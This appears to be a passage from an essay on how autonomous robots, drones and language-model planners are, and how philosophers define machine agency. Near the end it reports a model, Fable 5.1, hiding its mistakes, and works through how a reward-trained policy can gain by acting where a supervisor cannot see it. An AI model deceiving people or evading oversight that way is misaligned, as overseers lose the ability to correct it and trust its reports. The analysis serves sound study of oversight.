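| Humanoids in homes | Figure's staff; NEO's owner | Policy, or NEO's remote operator | Figure's robot finished 56% of chores unaided | NEO loses the chores that need an operator | Between versions | None known |
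| General control models | User, in a prompt | Policy, guided by the prompt | Varies with the task | Stop if the model runs in a data centre | Between versions | None known |
| Language-model planners | User, in a request | Planner | Can run for several minutes alone | No new steps if the model runs in a data centre | Within a job | None known |

People set the goal in all eight cases. An Amazon robot's trip to a charger may come closest to a lasting goal, since no customer ordered it, but Amazon's software sends the robot there so that it can carry more shelves. Most learning happens when a company retrains a model. A planner can change its approach during a job because its input includes a record of what has happened so far, but it can't use what it learned once that record is gone.

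These systems differ most in whether software or a person chooses the object to act on. A folding policy picks the next sock unsupervised, whereas a pilot using TFL-1 has to pick the car to target. Developers have mostly let software choose where a mistake would do little harm. The drones tested near Bakhmut are alarming because their software chose targets even though a mistake could do serious harm. The systems also differ in what happens when the communication link fails. A laundry robot can safely stop with a shirt half folded, but an attack drone that aborts its attack has wasted the flight.

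### Wide use and narrow software

Amazon's fleet fits the idea that the most widely used robots have the narrowest software. Nearly all of its roughly one million robots move shelves, carts or parcels, while a few thousand are more adaptable arms. Epoch AI also cites robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, which each do only one thing but make up a $10 billion market, and the thousands of self-driving trucks that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed, many of them in remote mines.

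Ukraine's ground robots are an exception. They completed more than 200,000 missions in eleven months with very little software, because human drivers supply the versatility. Robotaxis are a partial exception, since they only drive but do so on public streets. A general model can also be used for a narrow job, as π0.6 was at Ultra's packing stations.

Narrow software spreads more easily partly because it tends to do work that tolerates error. Epoch AI points out that an error of 10 cm hardly matters when a robot crosses a room but ruins an attempt to pick up a glass. Narrow software has also had longer to spread. Amazon's shelf carriers are more than a decade older than Physical Intelligence's first general model, so current numbers are weak evidence of how common general models will be in ten years.

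### Generality and supervision

The most general models don't necessarily need the most supervision. Ukraine's ground robots are among the narrowest systems, yet a person usually steers them the whole way. Vulcan's purpose-built software left more than a quarter of its requests to people, while Ultra's general model needed a person less than a twentieth of the time. Those two figures measure different things, but they don't show that the general model needs more help.

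How much supervision a robot needs seems to depend more on the job than on the breadth of its model. Robots running π0.6 needed human help more than twice as much of the time when folding laundry as when packing orders, though Ultra and Weave had each added their own data. Robots also need more supervision as their tasks differ more from what the model has practised. π0.7, for instance, fails more often on new tasks than on those in its training data. A customer who buys a general model for new jobs will therefore be using it where it is least reliable.

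Counts of interventions can also leave out work that people do beforehand. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself, but according to Epoch AI an employee first has to bring the robot to the right place.

### Independence in war and in warehouses

An enemy attacks the operator's link in a war, and nobody does in a warehouse. Let L be the share of jobs on which the link fails, and s the share of those jobs that the software can finish alone. Software that works without a link then saves

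L·s

of all jobs. Suppose that s is 50%. If jamming cuts the link on 60% of flights, the software saves 30 flights in every 100. If a warehouse network fails during one job in a thousand, it saves one job in 2,000. War clearly offers the larger reward for working without a link.

Amazon's shelf-carrying robots work without drivers, which makes them more independent than most Ukrainian ground robots, which stop without one. Warehouse companies have a different incentive for autonomy, which is to save on wages. If each of Amazon's million robots needed a driver for three shifts a day, the company would need three million drivers, twice its present workforce.

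There are exceptions on both sides. Fibre-optic drones keep the operator and prevent jamming from cutting off control, and Ultra has a reason to keep its remote staff because their corrections become training data. But the pressure towards autonomy in war is strong, and McAuliffe warns that the technology may outpace the frameworks Russia and Ukraine use to keep some human control over weapons.

### Agency as a matter of degree

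Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four properties in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* and say that a system has more agency the more of them it has, especially in combination. They decline to draw a line between agents and other machines. The table adds examples from the eight cases.

| Property | Meaning | A system with little of it | A system with a lot of it |
|---|---|---|---|
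| Underspecification | Reaches a goal without instructions on how to do so | A shelf carrier on its assigned route | A planner that decides how to group the laundry |
| Directness of impact | Affects the world with no person in between | DeepFleet, which only forecasts | A drone after lock-on |
| Goal-directedness | Acts as if built or trained for a measurable objective | A teleoperated ground robot | A policy trained by reward |
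| Long-term planning | Makes decisions that depend on one another over time | TFL-1, steering towards a car | A planner keeping track of a long job |

On this account, a machine can have a lot of operational autonomy but hardly any agency. Chan and colleagues put many factory robots in this category because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Amazon's shelf carriers nearly fit this description too. Planners score higher on underspecification and planning than anything the Berkeley towel-folding team had in 2010, so robots are gaining agency by this standard.

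Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They do not claim that machines are conscious or morally responsible. They base their use of the word on the relationship between a principal and an agent, such as a client and a contractor, in which the principal sets the task but leaves the method to the agent, who has different information and incentives.

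Other researchers have tried to put a number on agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions can change what it expects to observe next:

C = max I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the expected observation, I is the information that one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. C is 2 bits if four actions lead to four different observations, and zero if they all lead to the same one. In a simulated T-shaped maze, the measure distinguished between versions of a program designed to have zero, intermediate and high agency. This supports the idea that agency comes in degrees, but C measures control, not purpose, so a drone with precise steering could score well no matter who had chosen its target.

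Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gives the most confident account of where robots are heading. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company wants models that could in principle control any robot to perform any task. The description of the episode, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), gives 2030 as his median estimate for robots that run households entirely autonomously. It also mentions a "self-improvement flywheel", in which robots would improve by gathering experience at work and so be given more work.

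Robots still learn little from their own experience. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, Levine says that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations, and proposes that robots use their own experience to improve on the job and eventually throughout their lives. Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) says it is harder for a robot to improve from real-world experience and handle rare cases than to perform one impressive task on camera.

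His company would gain from the future he predicts, and robots that still fail at many practised chores are a long way from running a household. But people can check his forecast of 2030. It concerns operational autonomy, because even a robot that ran a household perfectly would be running it for the owner.

### Ends of one's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set a much higher bar, with three conditions that an agent must meet together:

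1. Individuality. The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, without an observer drawing the boundary.
2. Interactional asymmetry. The system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
3. Normativity. The system regulates what it does by goals or norms that arise from its own organisation.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions for agency. It builds its own membrane, powers its own movement, and ought to feed for its own sake, because it will fall apart if it doesn't. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits, but this isn't the kitten's agency because the mother is the source of the action. A Parkinson's tremor is caused by the person's own body, but it doesn't count as agency either, because it serves no norm.

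The second condition is the hardest to state exactly. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings, each changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations treat the two sides alike. An agent also changes p, one of the conditions that govern how the two sides interact:

Δp = H(S)

Someone who dives off a cliff falls in nearly the same way as someone who slips off it, but the diver used their muscles to switch from standing to falling.

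A folding robot arguably passes that part, because closing its gripper changes how the arm and the cloth affect each other. It fails the other two. Engineers decide where the robot ends, and the boundary is hard to find when a model in a data centre controls arms in another city. The robot's norms come from demonstrations or rewards that people chose. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system optimising "an externally fixed function" should not serve as a model of agency, and reinforcement learning usually optimises such a function.

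An agent doesn't have to be alive under this definition. A robot could qualify if its actions helped to maintain its own organisation, perhaps a set of habits that would fade unless it kept practising them. Driving itself to a charger isn't enough, because a shelf carrier with a flat battery stays intact and works again once somebody charges it, whereas a bacterium that has starved does not recover.

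Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same conditions to language models, so their findings bear on planners that use these models. They conclude that the models fail on individuality and normativity, and partly on asymmetry, since a prompt drives everything they do. They compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to pursue a goal. A planner's record of the job serves the same purpose as those notes. They considered it too early to judge how well robots run by vision-language-action models would meet the conditions. *Position* (2025) goes further and argues that agents built on language models struggle to satisfy any criterion of agency, although they appear to satisfy many.

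Randomness in a robot's behavior doesn't mean that the robot is making choices. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a language model is not the author of its varying outputs, because it neither acts for reasons nor owns those outputs as commitments. The argument also applies to π0, whose random starting numbers can determine which corner of a towel the robot reaches for without the robot preferring that corner.

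### Brooks's doubts about hands

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several kinds of industrial robot, often appears among the sceptics, but his doubts are about robots' skill. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that video of people can't teach a robot to use its hands because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In one laboratory film, a woman needs seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it, and four times as long when her fingertips are anaesthetised.

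Supporters of training robots on video argue that speech recognition and image labelling also looked impossible until developers trained large networks on enough data. Brooks answers that those successes depended on carefully designed ways of recording and preparing sound and pictures, and that no comparable technology exists for touch. He predicted that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

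The evidence since then is mixed. Training on human video raised the success rate of Figure's robot in unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56%, a strong result for a method Brooks calls an expensive mistake. But the test used toys, towels and bedding, and Brooks had accepted that folding towels needs little sense of touch. He also pointed to fifteen harder challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson. Epoch AI reports that Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on the ones they tried. One was turning a key, which Holson considers extremely hard without force sensing. The robot turned it, but took about five times as long as a person and did not try other locks.

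Even if Brooks is wrong, Barandiaran and colleagues could still be right, because a robot could light matches perfectly without having any reason of its own to do so.

### Who can intervene, and who answers for harm

Whether a robot has goals of its own may matter little to a lawyer or a safety inspector. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from law and economics, where an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and quotes a description of agency as an "ancient device for getting business done". People have long had problems with agents who know more than the person who hired them, or who do the job in a way that person would not have accepted.

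On this view, what matters about the drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is who launched it, what they told it to attack and whether anyone could have called it off. If NEO injures a visitor, the owner may have asked for the task, a remote worker may have been steering the robot, and 1X will have written the software. A theory of the robot's mind would not settle how to divide the blame among them.

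Chan and colleagues call such systems agentic but still hold developers and operators responsible. They compare them to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also want scrutiny of the commercial pressures behind developers' decisions. Keshet reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that these systems are not moral agents and so can't be blamed.

A person may be answerable for a drone without being able to control it. After lock-on, a pilot whose link has failed can only wait, but still answers for the launch and the choice of target, while the manufacturer answers for how the drone behaves alone. This division of responsibility works badly when people can't predict that behaviour, so it depends on testing and disclosure. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which covers AI agents in general and adopts the four properties of Chan and colleagues, found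 that only 19.4% of the systems it listed disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

### Would it adapt if its actions worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that doesn't require looking for a mind. Under this test, something is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

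Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice on the floor means that it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, the same sum gives 0.30, and going left becomes the better choice. A real mouse would learn to switch after enough attempts, but a clockwork mouse built to go right would keep going right.

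By this test, DeepFleet is not an agent that steers traffic, because in Amazon's published experiments its forecasts had no effect on the robots and so it had no consequences to adapt to. The process that trained it does count as an agent, with accuracy as its objective, because it adjusts the network to reduce prediction error and would produce a different network if the floors or the scoring changed. The answer for DeepFleet could change if Amazon routed robots by the forecasts and retrained the model on the resulting traffic. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar loop in systems that recommend content, where a program can come to influence people in a goal-directed way through a model of their behaviour. A forecaster in such a loop might come to favour predictions that make traffic easier to predict, though there is no evidence that DeepFleet does this.

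A fixed folding policy usually fails the test of whether a system adapts when its commands have different effects. Suppose somebody rewires the gripper so that the command to close makes it open. The policy reacts to each new picture, but it still sends "close" whenever the picture shows a sleeve between the fingers, so it drops the sleeve every time. Kenton and colleagues say most learned policies also fail once training has ended. Skild's controller may be an exception, because it changes how it moves when a motor jams. A model can learn during training to detect that its commands have stopped working and to try others, so it may pass the test for the kinds of change it has practised.

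A policy still in training passes the test with the same rewired gripper. Under Recap, the training method behind π\*0.6, the attempts would fail and the estimate of progress would stop rising. The program would label the movements responsible as bad, and after enough attempts and retraining the policy would probably learn to send "open" when it needs to grip. But the system that adapts includes the people who judge each attempt, reset the table and start the retraining. If robots learned on the job, as Levine hopes they will, more of that adaptation would happen inside the machine.

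Planners can sometimes pass this test without retraining, because a person can tell them in words what has changed. Butter-Bench included something close to the test, though not by design. Once the instructions mentioned that the robot had wheels, a model stopped sending it down stairs. With the same weights, the model planned differently because it had learned from the instructions what its actions would do. Claude Mythos Preview's repeated failures on a longer walking course showed that this ability has limits.

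### What the test leaves open

Meeting Kenton's definition shows that a system steers towards something, but not that the aim is its own. A firm that changes its prices when customers change their habits meets the definition, and so does a thermostat if its designers count as part of the system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition but calls the result "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally apply looser conditions for agency to machines than others apply to people.

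The test also depends on how the system is described. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable, such as the slipperiness of the ice, a mechanism, so two versions of essentially the same model can give different answers. It also calls the procedure theoretical and proposes a graded measure that doesn't require separating mechanisms from other variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that their answers are relative to the chosen variables, but still regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their direction from the process that made them. This seems right for the folding robot, because the source of its aim is the company that trained it.

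### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Chan and colleagues could accept that no robot maintains itself as a bacterium does, and Barandiaran and colleagues could accept that planners need fewer instructions than they used to. They still differ over whether it matters where a goal comes from.

People's goals, like a trained robot's, come partly from outside, through evolution, parents and employers. But Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a person takes in a social norm and is then affected in some way by living up to it or failing to. A badly folded shirt has no effect on the robot that folded it. Companies do replace policies that fold badly, but that is selection from outside, as when a breeder picks which dogs to keep, and nothing suggests that folding policies act to avoid replacement.

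Fable 5.1's denials are a harder case because avoiding blame was presumably not part of the assigned task. If the model hid its mistakes across many unrelated jobs, and did so more when discovery was more likely to have bad consequences for it, that would be evidence of an aim beyond the task. One staged situation can't distinguish such an aim from a habit of giving answers that sounded good in training.

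Another dispute is whether agency is a property of the machine or depends on how people describe it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that each condition in the 2009 definition depends on a prior choice, such as where to draw the boundary or which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a bacterium draws its own boundary whether or not anyone is looking. That answer works well for individuality but less well for asymmetry, because they concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as changing the terms of an interaction. Abel and colleagues have the stronger argument about robots, because people choose a robot's boundaries.

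There is also a practical worry that calling a robot an agent hides the people behind it, from remote operators to the workers who film their own chores. Chan and colleagues share this worry but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who decide in advance that a machine can't have agency may not recognise when they are handing over their own. They cite research in which people in an emergency followed robots into further danger because they trusted the robots' designers. Describing who did what in each case reduces both risks more than either choice of word does.

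The view that only intervention and responsibility matter has a weakness of its own, because a system's inner workings can affect whether intervention succeeds. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner whose actions a human can override, and find that it generally does better by taking the overrides into account. Suppose that a quick way to clear a table earns 10 points, or nothing if a person stops the robot, and that a slow way always earns 6. If a person stops the quick way with probability q, a policy trained for the highest average reward prefers it when

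10·(1 − q) > 6

which means whenever q is below 0.4. Closer supervision makes the slow way more attractive, as its designers would want. But the robot could also gain by working where the supervisor can't see it, which lowers q.

Engineers can reduce a policy's incentive to avoid its operator. Recap labels every human correction as a good movement, so training pushes the policy towards what the operator did. A stop button wired directly to the motors works whatever the policy has learned, but pressing it may make a standing humanoid fall.
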